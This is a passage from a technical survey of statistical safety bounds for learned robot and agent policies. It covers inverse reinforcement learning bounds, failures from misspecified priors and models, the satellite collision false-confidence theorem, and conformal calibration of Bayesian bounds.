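(1/(1 − γ)) √( ln(2k/δ) / (2m) )

of the true counts with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding this margin to the largest observed difference gives an upper bound on the loss, which holds for all policies and all weights at once. With 8 features, γ = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the margin is 17.0 after one demonstration, although no count can exceed 10.

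The best-known published version, Syed and Schapire's 2008 theorem, gives an even looser bound of (3/(1 − γ)) √( 2 ln(2k/δ) / m ). This is six times the margin above because the theorem allows for features as low as −1 and for other errors in the learning algorithm.

### Sampling rewards from the posterior

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the worst weights with weights that are plausible given the demonstrated actions. They assume that the demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability

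P(a | s, R) = exp(c·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(c·Q(s, b)), summing over all actions b.

In the Boltzmann model, a demonstrator makes a mistake less often the more return it loses, as measured by Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter c sets how reliable the demonstrator is. Actions are random at c = 0 and approach optimal as c grows.

The bound for a policy π then takes four steps:

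1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior, using a random walk that solves the MDP anew for each proposed reward.
2. For each one, calculate the loss of π, which is the best return under that reward minus the return of π.
3. Sort the losses and find the 1 − δ quantile.
4. Move a few places up the list to allow for the limited number of samples, to position N(1 − δ) + z√(Nδ(1 − δ)) − ½, rounded up, where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence in the quantile.

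The grid-world runs kept 495 samples. For a 95% credible bound, the quantile is the 471st smallest loss, and adding the margin raises the bound to the 478th. The margin accounts only for the sampling error of the computer run, not for a wrong prior or a wrong model of the demonstrator.

### Grid worlds and driving

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grid worlds with eight types of terrain. The demonstrations were optimal, and c was 100. For this comparison, they applied both bounds to policies from the same feature-matching algorithm.

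| Demonstrations | Syed and Schapire's bound | 95% Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142.59 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 63.77 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 47.53 | 0.13 |

The largest possible loss in these worlds is 10, so the frequentist bounds in the table are all useless. Brown and Niekum calculate that Syed and Schapire's bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, which the Bayesian bound reached with one. The Bayesian bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of cases.

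Loose constants account for a large part of that factor. Brown and Niekum's printed formula gives 102 for one demonstration instead of 142.59, which would reduce 23,146 to about 11,800. The simpler Hoeffding margin above falls to 0.94 after about 330 demonstrations, which is enough if the policy reproduces the observed feature averages.

Most of the remaining advantage probably comes from the demonstrator model. Each demonstration contains 100 actions, and with c at 100, each action nearly rules out any reward under which another action would have been clearly better. The feature-count bound reduces the same demonstration to eight averages. A frequentist who trusted the demonstrator to be optimal could discard every reward that the actions contradict, without needing a prior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends this approach, which uses the set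 of feasible rewards, to demonstrators who are not optimal.

The test was also favourable, because the true weights came from the same uniform distribution that served as the prior. When Brown and Niekum made the demonstrator take a random action 20% of the time, the bounds with c between 1 and 10 were nearly always correct and still tighter than the largest observed difference in feature counts. With c at 50, they often fell below the true loss, because the calculation treated the demonstrator's mistakes as preferences. Brown and Niekum left the choice of c for a given person to future work.

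An experiment in a driving simulator used a single demonstration of 100 steps to rank three policies. The demonstrator avoided collisions and changed lanes at random.

| Policy | Collisions | Largest feature-count difference | 95% Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

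Ranking by feature counts puts the only safe policy last. That policy prefers one lane, which produces a large difference in lane counts, whereas collisions last so few steps that they barely affect the counts. The Bayesian bound ranks the policies correctly because the demonstrator repeatedly steered around cars, which is improbable for someone who doesn't mind hitting them. The experiment had no true reward function, so it tests the ranking but not whether the bounds were correct.

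### Bayesian REX and policies that exploit the reward

Solving an MDP for every sampled reward is feasible in a grid world but not in a video game, where one sample can take more than ten hours. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid this with a method called Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX). It uses rankings of demonstrations in place of individual actions. The probability that someone prefers demonstration j to demonstration i is

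exp(β·R(j)) / ( exp(β·R(i)) + exp(β·R(j)) ),

where R(j) is the total reward of demonstration j and β measures how reliable the rankings are. A neural network first learns 64 features from the demonstrations. The researchers then freeze the network and sample only the 64 weights, so each sample needs a few multiplications. A laptop can draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

The method received 12 ranked demonstrations of each of five Atari games, without the scores. The 95% lower bound for a policy was the 5th percentile of its returns under all the sampled rewards. One policy did nothing, which in some games keeps the player alive for up to 99,994 steps, so even a tiny positive reward per step adds up to a high return.

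| Game and policy | True score | Mean predicted return | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, trained on the true score | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout, trained on the true score | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest, trained on the true score | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
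| Seaquest, does nothing | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

In Beam Rider, the lower bound revealed the exploit that the mean had missed. Under the posterior, an idle step could be slightly good or slightly bad, and this uncertainty added up over nearly 100,000 steps. In Breakout, the bound correctly put the idle policy below the one trained on the true score, but it also rated the best policy as by far the riskiest, because none of the demonstrations had come close to its score. The method failed in Seaquest, where idling scored far higher than playing under at least 95% of the sampled rewards. In the other two games, Enduro and Space Invaders, the mean alone ranked the idle policy last.

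Adding one ranked example of idling to the Seaquest data lowered the bound for the idle policy to −578.2, and adding two rankings corrected the order in Breakout. But the researchers already knew which exploit to demonstrate. The bounds are also in units of the learned reward, not game points, so the experiments can't be used to check how often a 95% bound is correct.

Episode length also distorted the bounds for human players. In Space Invaders, the lower bound was higher for a player who hid behind a shelter and scored 0 than for one who shot only every other column of aliens and scored 315. Comparing only the first 600 steps of each game corrected the order. In another Beam Rider test, a policy trained on the learned reward scored 649 and had a lower bound of 38.1, while one trained on the game's true score reached 2,135 but had a lower bound of 19.5. This mistake is especially worrying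 because engineers will usually want to certify a policy they trained on the learned reward.

### When to stop asking for demonstrations

A robot can also use the posterior bound to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) rescale the loss so that the best policy has a loss of 0 and a policy that acts at random has a loss of 1. The robot stops once the upper bound on this rescaled loss falls below a threshold the user chooses. In small grid worlds, the bound was close to zero after five or six demonstrations. For a threshold of 0.1, the Hoeffding-based theorems require between 1.6 million and 3.7 million demonstrations.

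With simulated demonstrators, the rate of stopping too early stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Eleven people then taught the robot two tasks, and 14% of their demonstrations were suboptimal in one task and 8% in the other. The rule required demonstrations in about a quarter of the states, compared with 45% to 69% for two simpler stopping rules. Participants rated its policies higher on average, but the differences were not statistically significant.

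Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot choose where to ask. It picks the starting state whose demonstration should reveal most about where its current policy is making costly mistakes. They prove a limit on the expected number of queries needed before the loss is below ε with posterior probability 1 − δ. With A actions and S states, the limit is at most

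4 ln 3 · S²A³(A − 1)⁴ / ( δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² ),

where β measures the demonstrator's reliability, as c does above. For 100 states, 4 actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to about 1.5 trillion queries. In their experiment on a 10 × 10 grid with β = 4, a variant of the method reached this standard within 50. A Bayesian guarantee can therefore be as loose as a Hoeffding bound when it has to predict the amount of data needed in advance. The posterior quantile is tight because it uses the demonstrations that actually arrived.

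Frequentist bounds have also improved. With n demonstrations, the older bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a bound on the gap between the learned policy's behaviour and the demonstrator's that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so halving that error takes only twice as many. If no reward in the assumed class explains the demonstrator, the guarantee is relative to the best reward in the class.

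Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on this to choose the environments in which the demonstrator performs. In random mazes, their method without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. But their confidence set is valid only after a warm-up whose exact length depends on the unknown reward, and the information the warm-up requires grows with the fourth power of a demonstration's length. In the experiments, they set the warm-up to a third of the budget, so the theorem doesn't certify those results. The method gets tighter bounds without a prior, but its theory assumes that the demonstrator's randomness follows a known formula, which is much the same demonstrator model as the Bayesian bounds use.

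### Which assumptions the bounds share

| Assumption | Hoeffding feature-count bound | Brown and Niekum's Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features | Needed | Needed |
| Engineers can calculate the policy's feature counts | Needed | Needed |
| The demonstrator is optimal | Needed for a comparison with the best policy | Not needed, but mistakes must follow the Boltzmann model with a suitable c |
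| Demonstrations are complete, independent runs | Needed | Not needed |
| The prior over weights is reasonable | Not needed | Needed |

The feature-count bound still has a clear meaning when the demonstrator is poor, because it limits how much worse the policy is than the demonstrator. The Bayesian bound gives a stronger guarantee, relative to the best possible policy, but this requires distinguishing the demonstrator's mistakes from their preferences. Suppose someone always passes an obstacle on the left out of habit, although the right is better. If c times the difference in return is 1, each pass on the left multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong preference by e, and ten independent passes multiply them by about 22,000. Brown and Niekum reduce this effect by deleting repeated state–action pairs, which limits how much a habit in one place can count.

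Real people don't follow the Boltzmann model exactly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes faulty. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild departures can cause very large errors. Trinh and colleagues' method tolerated a small share of suboptimal demonstrations, which is consistent with this conclusion because scattered mistakes tend to cancel out, whereas a consistent habit does not. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to extend Bayesian IRL to tasks with more dimensions, where such errors would be harder to spot.

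Neither kind of bound protects against a missing reward feature. In Brown and Niekum's driving simulator, the car can sense when it is tailgating, but the reward features cover only lanes and collisions. A policy that tailgates constantly can have the same feature counts as one that keeps its distance, so neither bound can distinguish them, no matter how many demonstrations show a driver keeping back. Bayesian REX learns its features, but Brown, Coleman and colleagues still list good features as an assumption of their bounds and leave detecting missing ones to future work.

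Engineers can reduce this risk by including many features. Going from 8 features to 800 widens the Hoeffding margin by only 34%, because the number of features, k, appears inside a logarithm. The largest observed difference may also grow, since the policy can differ from the demonstrator on each added feature.

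## How a wrong prior or model breaks a credible bound

In the running example, only the engineer with the informative Beta(1, 9000) prior could certify a violation rate below 0.1% after a thousand clean trials. Suppose the robot's true rate is exactly 0.1%. The prior counts as 9,000 extra clean trials, so after k violations the 95% credible bound equals the Clopper–Pearson bound for k violations in 10,000 trials. That bound is 0.03% for no violations, 0.09% for four and 0.105% for five. It is therefore below the true rate whenever the thousand real trials produce four or fewer violations, which happens 99.6% of the time, so the 95% credible bound has a coverage of about 0.4% at this true rate.

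The prior can also outweigh the trial data. If 1,000 trials produce four violations, that is four times what the limit allows, and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.91%, but the engineer with the informative prior would still certify the policy.

A Bayesian would reply that such policies are very rare, since the prior gives rates above 0.1% a probability of 0.999^9000, or about 1 in 8,000. Coverage is 100% for rates up to 0.03%, which have 93% of the prior probability. It drops to 26% just above 0.03% and keeps falling overall, but the average over the prior is still 95%, as the calculation in the first section implies.

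Frequentists answer that this average is meaningful only if the prior is right. Suppose 5% of the policies that vendors submit have a true rate of 0.1%. Based on the prior, the engineer expects about one policy that bad among 8,000 submissions, but there are 400, and nearly all of them pass.

### How much data it takes to correct a prior

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem from the first section applies if the prior gives some weight to values near the truth and the model is smooth, has a fixed number of unknowns and describes the data correctly. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution centred on the estimate a frequentist would use. For a small violation rate θ, the posterior's standard deviation is about √(θ/n).

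The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. A Beta(1, b) prior adds b imagined clean trials, which pull the estimate down by roughly bθ/n once n is much larger than b. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the pull in the units that matter for coverage:

b √(θ/n).

The prior becomes harmless only when n is much larger than b²θ, which is 81,000 here. The next table shows how slowly coverage recovers when the true rate is 0.1%.

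| Real trials | Expected violations | Coverage of the 95% credible bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 30% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 92% |

Reducing the prior's pull to a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 8 million trials. Anyone who could run that many wouldn't need the prior, because 2,995 trials without a violation are enough for a frequentist certificate. Engineers use informative priors when trials are scarce, and in that case the theorem gives no guarantee. With only one expected violation, the posterior is far from normal.

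Models with many unknowns have the same problem. Freedman (1999) warns in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters* that the data outweigh the prior only when the sample is large relative to the number of parameters. An MDP with 100 states and 10 actions has 99,000 free transition probabilities, so a log of a million transitions contains only about ten per probability on average.

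### Why more data may not correct a prior over functions

A GP prior describes a whole function, which has infinitely many unknowns. Freedman's paper simplifies Cox's 1993 examples, in which a smooth function is observed with noise at n points and the prior is Gaussian, much as in safe robot tuning. Freedman represents the function as a list of numbers β₁, β₂, β₃ and so on, with later numbers describing finer detail. The data measure each number with noise variance 1/n. The prior for βᵢ is normal with mean 0 and, in the leading case, variance 1/i². This choice reflects a belief that fine detail is small.

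The posterior mean of βᵢ is its measured value multiplied by

n / (n + i²).

With n = 10,000, the estimate of the tenth number is 99% of its measured value; for the hundredth it is half, and for the thousandth 1%. More data push the crossover further out, and in a model with finitely many unknowns it eventually passes the last one. This model has infinitely many, so the prior always dominates beyond the crossover.

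A 95% credible ball contains every function within a certain total squared distance of the posterior mean. Freedman proved that, even when the true function is drawn from the prior, the ball's coverage never settles at 95% for an individual function, although it averages 95% over the prior at every sample size. For almost every function, coverage comes arbitrarily close to zero at some sample sizes. Those sample sizes are rare, and typical shortfalls are mild. In the leading case, a function whose fine detail is two standard deviations larger than expected has a coverage of about 84% in large samples.

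Coverage is much worse if the prior assumes too much smoothness. Suppose the true values of βᵢ² shrink like 1/i^1.5 instead of 1/i². At n = 10,000, the squared distance between the truth and the posterior mean is about 0.17, while the 95% credible ball extends only to 0.018. Its coverage is practically zero, and more data makes the mismatch worse because the ball shrinks faster than the error. An engineer tuning a robot with a GP therefore can't assume that further tests will compensate for a kernel that is too smooth.

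### When the data model is wrong

A correct prior doesn't help if the likelihood is wrong. The posterior then settles on the member of the assumed model nearest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio of the data's true probability to the probability the model gives them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior is still approximately normal in large samples, but its width comes from the wrong model and can be far too small or far too large.

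In one example, an analyst estimates a mean from n measurements and assumes the noise has a standard deviation of 1, when it is really σ. The posterior is centered correctly, but its 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on each side, and 95% coverage requires 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 3, the interval contains the true mean only 49% of the time. More data do not change this, because both widths shrink at the same rate.

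Correlated trials cause the same fault, as in the earlier case of 100 sessions in which all ten trials in a session have the same outcome. If the true rate is just above 0.30%, all the sessions are clean 74% of the time. The uniform-prior credible bound and the Clopper–Pearson bound are then both 0.30%, which is below the true rate, so their coverage is 26% instead of 95%. The informative prior has the same coverage just above its own lowest bound, because adding nine imagined trials to each real one overstates the evidence from a clean record tenfold, just as counting ten dependent trials as independent does.

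If the violation rate drifts, the bounds converge on the wrong value. Suppose wear raises a robot's violation rate steadily from 0 to 0.4% over the thousand trials. The closest constant-rate model has a rate of 0.2%, but the next run will break the constraint with probability 0.4%. If no trial violates the constraint, which happens 13.5% of the time, both bounds are 0.30%, which is too low for the next run. Pooling the records of ten such robots makes the problem worse, because both bounds are then below 0.4% about 98% of the time.

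An inaccurate simulator also gives a precise bound on the wrong quantity. A million violation-free runs bound the simulator's violation rate at 0.0003%. If the simulated floor is never wet, this bound gives no information about how the robot behaves on a wet floor.

Frequentist bounds avoid only some of these faults:

| Fault | Credible bound | Frequentist bound |
|---|---|---|
| The prior gives the truth too little weight | Can fail | Unaffected |
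| Trials are correlated | Can fail | Can fail |
| The violation rate drifts | Can fail | Can fail |
| The simulator differs from the robot | Can fail | Can fail |
| The noise is larger than assumed | Can fail | GP bounds can fail, Hoeffding's bound is unaffected |
| The kernel is wrong | Can fail | Can fail |

Bayesians and frequentists can both correct some of these problems, for example by accounting for sessions when trials are correlated. If the observations are independent but the noise model is wrong, a frequentist can estimate the spread from the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart describe the standard correction, the sandwich covariance, which gives valid large-sample confidence sets for the nearest model. This helps when the nearest model has the right mean, as in their example, but not when there is drift.

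A safety guarantee that doesn't use probabilities still needs a correct model. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026), the robot starts with a set of possible next states for every state and action, and it acts only if all of them are safe and leave it a safe way to continue. The guarantee is absolute, with no prior or error level, but it requires every set to contain the true next state. If one set omits it, the robot may enter an unsafe state that the calculation had ruled out. Wrong limits on the RKHS norm caused this kind of failure in the SafeOpt experiments.

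### Satellites and the false confidence theorem

A flat prior can also be dangerous, though it is meant to favour nothing. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) found this problem in the standard method for predicting satellite collisions. The method uses tracking data to estimate how far apart two satellites will be at their closest approach. In the simplest case, the error is normal with the same standard deviation S in both directions of the plane in which they pass each other. The satellites collide if the true distance is less than their combined radius R.

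With a flat prior over positions, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on the estimate. If the estimated miss distance is zero, the probability of collision is

1 − exp( −R² / (2S²) ).

For a combined radius of 10 m and a tracking error of 100 m, the collision probability is 0.5%. If the tracking error rises to 1,000 m, the probability falls to 0.005%. The best estimate is a direct hit in both cases, but the worse data make the satellites look a hundred times safer. Engineers call this effect probability dilution. It occurs because the posterior spreads over a larger area while the collision zone stays the same size, so more of the probability falls outside the zone and counts as "no collision".

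For a given tracking error, the formula gives the highest risk when the estimated miss distance is zero. With an error of 100 m, the analyst will therefore be at least 99.5% confident of safety whatever the estimated miss distance, even if the satellites are about to collide. A delivery robot using the same calculation would always be at least 99.5% confident of missing a pedestrian if it located them with an error of 5 m and the combined radius was 0.5 m.

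Balch and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. For any true value θ, and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ and satisfies

P( posterior probability of A ≥ 1 − α | θ ) ≥ p.

This means that some false claim will almost certainly receive a high posterior probability. The proof takes a neighbourhood of the true value so small that the posterior rarely gives it a probability above α, and lets A be everything outside that neighbourhood. The theorem requires only that the posterior has a density with a finite maximum, so it covers nearly all the continuous posteriors that people use, however much data they have.

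Suppose a robot's true violation rate is 0.2%. The claim that the rate lies outside the interval from 0.199% to 0.201% is then false. With a uniform prior and 1,000 trials, the posterior density never exceeds 1,001, so the interval gets at most 2% of the probability and the false claim gets at least 98%, whatever happens in the trials. This example is harmless because nobody would certify a robot by claiming that its violation rate lies outside such a narrow interval.

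The theorem alone doesn't support Balch and colleagues' broad conclusion that on this question "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong". *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) emphasises that it proves only that some affected claims exist. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, add that such claims needn't cause concern unless they matter in practice. They found the worst cases among non-linear functions of several unknowns. In one example, they estimated the ratio of two means from 100 measurements of each. The true ratio was 10, but in more than 80% of datasets the posterior gave the range from 6 to 14 a probability of at most 5%. The true means were 0.1 and 0.01 and the standard error of each estimate was 0.1, so the data contained almost no information about the ratio.

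With a uniform prior, a one-sided credible bound on a single violation rate almost coincides with the Clopper–Pearson bound, so high posterior confidence in a false claim of safety is about as rare as it should be. The risk of false confidence arises when engineers put flat priors on several basic quantities, such as coordinates, and then calculate the probability of an accident from them.

### Whether the satellite probabilities are wrong

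Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, attribute the problem to the flat prior, which the usual derivation leaves unstated. This prior is uniform over an infinite plane, so nearly all of its weight lies outside the collision zone. They consider it a reasonable statement of ignorance, but the collision probability calculated from it matches the long-run frequency of collisions only if real miss distances are distributed the same way, which no one has shown.

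If the flat prior did match reality, the diluted probability would match the actual collision rate. About one in 20,000 encounters with an estimated miss distance of zero and a tracking error of 1,000 m would end in a collision. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman compare this with two cars parked somewhere in a large car park, which are probably not next to each other, but only because there are so many other spaces. They accept that a diluted probability is no evidence of safety, but they defend ignoring it. Manoeuvres use up mission time and carry their own risks, so they argue that an operator should need positive evidence of danger before making one.

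A frequentist looks at the encounters that really would end in a collision and calculates how many of them trigger a warning. If operators manoeuvre when the computed probability exceeds a threshold T, the share of direct hits they detect is approximately

1 − 2T S²/R²,

or zero if this is negative. For a threshold of 0.044%, which NASA used for high-risk encounters, and a combined radius of 10 m, operators would detect 91% of direct hits with a tracking error of 100 m and 65% with an error of 200 m. Above 337 m, they would detect none. The flat-prior calculation can thus predict few collisions overall while missing every one that occurs.

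Morris and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.01%, applied one day before closest approach, gave average detection rates over recorded encounters of 71% for the Terra satellite, 70% for NOAA 20 and 39% for the Fermi space telescope. They describe a frequentist alternative that assumes a direct hit unless the tracking data make one implausible. With an error level of 0.01%, this would detect 99.99% of direct hits, but NASA's preliminary analysis suggests it would require about eight times as many manoeuvres. At that error level, a tracking error of 1,000 m would mean a manoeuvre whenever the estimated miss distance is below 4.3 km. An error level of 10% would detect 90% of direct hits, more than the current rule detects on any of the three missions.

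Statisticians have also disagreed about the cause. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, blame the Bayesian calculation and propose using a confidence distribution instead, which looks like a posterior but has confidence bounds as its quantiles. They simulated satellites that would barely collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2, drawing 100,000 datasets for each noise level. As the noise increased, the average posterior probability of safety rose. At every noise level, the confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in safety in only about 5% of datasets.

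In one of their datasets, the observed distance was 5 and the noise standard deviation was 2.5. The posterior median was 5.61, because a flat prior over the plane gives more weight to large distances, which cover more area. The median of the confidence distribution was 4.29. The posterior therefore gave a collision a probability of just under 5%, compared with 22% for the confidence distribution.

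*Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Martin, Balch and Ferson, 2021) agrees that this works for the question satellite operators care about, which is whether the distance is below a limit, but shows that it fails for other claims. In simulations with a true distance of 2, the confidence distribution tended to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance was either below 1.5 or above 2.5. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) objects that the theorem doesn't apply here, because the confidence distribution puts a lump of probability on a single value and so has no finite maximum density. The simulations, however, don't rely on the theorem.

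Martin and colleagues prefer to give up the rule that belief in a claim and belief in its opposite add up to one. They set the belief in a claim to one minus the plausibility of the most plausible value that would make the claim false. With poor tracking data, an analyst may have little belief in either "collision" or "no collision", which seems a fair description of the evidence. The operator must still decide whether to manoeuvre. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, complain that many proposals for a replacement cover the theory but not such practical questions. NASA and the French, European and Japanese centres they list all compare the collision probability with a threshold.

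### Checking a prior before relying on it

In a prior predictive check, the engineer compares the data the prior predicts with the data observed. The Beta(1, 9000) prior gives a 90% chance of no violations in 1,000 trials, a 1% chance of two or more and a 0.1% chance of three or more. The engineer might therefore reject the prior after two or more violations. If the true rate is 0.3%, the engineer would reject it 80% of the time, but if the true rate is 0.1%, only 26% of the time. A clean record always passes the check and also gives the lowest bound. The check can catch a badly wrong prior, but distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from much lower rates takes thousands of trials, however the engineer analyses them.

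Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other reasonable priors, and its result depends heavily on which ones the engineer tries. Suppose a cautious engineer gives 90% weight to Beta(1, 9000) and 10% to the uniform prior. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is still 0.030%, so it appears robust. But the uniform prior predicts about 500 violations on average, so a clean record leaves it almost no weight. Including it has an effect only after three or more violations, when the bound rises above 0.1%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the mixed prior raises coverage from 0.4% to 8%. A more informative test would use priors that also predict few violations but put more weight on rates around 0.1%.

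For a GP, the length scale is the obvious quantity to vary. In the earlier example with a single test result of 1, the rule of thumb β = 2 allowed settings up to 0.46 length scales away, where the GP gives a 2.3% probability of unsafe performance. If the true length scale is half the assumed one, the same setting is 0.92 true length scales away, and the probability is about 20%. Fitting the length scale to the data doesn't help much here, because one test contains almost no information about it.

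Changing the kernel can't fix every fault. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) gives an example in which each measurement comes from one of two functions, depending on a hidden condition. The standard GP assumes a single function, so with more data its posterior narrows around a function between the two. Suppose a robot's performance is unsafe below 0, and at some setting it is 3 on a dry floor and −1 on a wet one. If half the tests take place on each floor and nobody records which, the GP's mean approaches 1 and its standard deviation approaches 0. SafeOpt would accept the setting, although half the runs are unsafe.

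Lau and colleagues change how the posterior is fitted. The standard method scores each function separately by how well it predicts the data, then averages the scores. Theirs averages the functions' predictions first and scores the result, so it can keep two functions when neither explains the data alone. In the example, this would reveal the two floor conditions. In their experiments with misspecified models, the method's predictive distributions were better calibrated than those of standard GPs, but good calibration across test problems is weaker than a guarantee for each function.

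Engineers may also know less about their priors in future, because language models have begun to write them. In Yu, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation*, a language model reads documents about a task and writes the GP's mean, kernel and initial data. The program checks that the result is valid code with a usable kernel, but those checks can't establish that the prior is right. The paper measures the error by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence κ between the belief that the documents justify and the belief that the code contains. It then proves a limit on the average regret, which is how far the chosen settings fall short of the best one. A wrong prior adds

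Δ √κ

to this limit, where Δ is the largest possible shortfall in one step. A divergence of 0.01 therefore adds a tenth of the largest shortfall.

Yu and colleagues explain that this term can vanish as data accumulate if the function lies in the kernel's RKHS and the prior allows the program to collect observations that correct it. If the kernel is wrong, part of the worst-case error may never disappear. Their program can try any setting, but safe exploration limits which settings can be tried, so a wrong prior is harder to correct. An overly cautious prior can rule out the tests that would relax it, and the error in an overconfident prior may become apparent only when the robot breaks the constraint.

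## Calibrating Bayesian bounds on held-out data

Engineers can measure how far a Bayesian model's bounds miss, even though they often can't tell whether its prior or data model is wrong. They compare the model's predictions with outcomes not used to fit it, then widen or narrow the bounds to match. The model determines where the resulting hybrid bound is wide or narrow, and the held-out data determine its overall width. The guarantee is frequentist and doesn't depend on the prior, but it holds only on average and requires a lot of data when the permitted error is small.

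### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the most common way to calibrate a Bayesian bound on held-out data. An engineer fits the model on one part of the data and holds out the other n cases. Suppose the model predicts how far the robot's arm will stay from the marked zone in a run and gives a standard deviation for each prediction, and the engineer wants a lower bound on that distance.

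1. For each held-out run, calculate a score: the predicted clearance minus the actual clearance, divided by the predicted standard deviation.
2. Sort the scores and let q be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new run, set the lower bound to the predicted clearance minus q predicted standard deviations.

With 199 held-out runs and δ = 5%, q is the 190th smallest score, because 200 × 0.95 = 190. Suppose q is 2.4. If the model predicts a clearance of 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, the calibrated bound is 10 − 2.4 × 3 = 2.8 cm. The model's own 95% bound, which uses the normal quantile of 1.645, would be 5.1 cm.

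The proof assumes that the 199 held-out runs and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. If the runs are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 200 positions in the combined ranking. The bound holds if the new score is among the lowest 190, which has a probability of 190/200, or 95%.

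The argument does not require the model to be right, so a model with poor predictions or misleading standard deviations still gives a valid bound, though a loose one. The calibrated bound is no longer a credible bound, because its 95% describes how often the procedure's bounds hold, not a posterior probability.

### What one calibration set guarantees

The 95% is an average over new cases and over calibration sets. An engineer usually has only one calibration set, and its true coverage may be higher or lower. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the coverage follows

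Beta(k, n + 1 − k),

where k is the position of the chosen score. This is the result on ordered random numbers behind the Clopper–Pearson bound, since each score's quantile level is a uniform random number between 0 and 1.

For the 190th of 199 scores, coverage follows a Beta(190, 10) distribution, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 95%, and one in twenty gives less than 92.2%. An engineer who wants at least 95% coverage from this set, with 95% confidence, should use the 195th score instead. Four held-out scores lie above it, and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the miss rate for four misses in 199 is below 5%.

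In *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, Snell and Griffiths (2025) take a Bayesian approach. They treat the calibration set as fixed and the future loss as uncertain, and report a distribution for that loss instead of a single average.

### The limit for rare violations

The position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ can't exceed n, so n must be at least 1/δ − 1. With 199 held-out cases, the smallest possible δ is 0.005. A δ of 0.0001 requires at least 9,999 cases, and with fewer the only valid bound is infinite. A good prior doesn't reduce the number of cases required, because the proof doesn't use the prior.

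The robot's thousand trials are just enough for δ = 0.1%, if the engineer recorded the clearance in each and kept all of them out of the model's training data. The bound is then the largest of the thousand scores. Averaged over calibration sets, it fails in 1 of 1,001 new runs. The failure rate varies between calibration sets, however, following a Beta(1, 1000) distribution. Its 95% upper limit is 0.30%, the same as for a thousand trials without a failure, because no calibration score exceeds the bound. Limiting the failure rate to 0.1% with 95% confidence again requires 2,995 cases, and limiting it to 0.01% requires about 30,000.

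An engineer with too few cases to calibrate at 0.01% could calibrate at 5% and extrapolate. For a normal distribution, the 99.99% quantile is 2.26 times the 95% quantile, so a q of 2.4 would become 5.4. This assumes that the model's tail has the right shape, which 199 cases barely test.

### Recalibrated Gaussian processes

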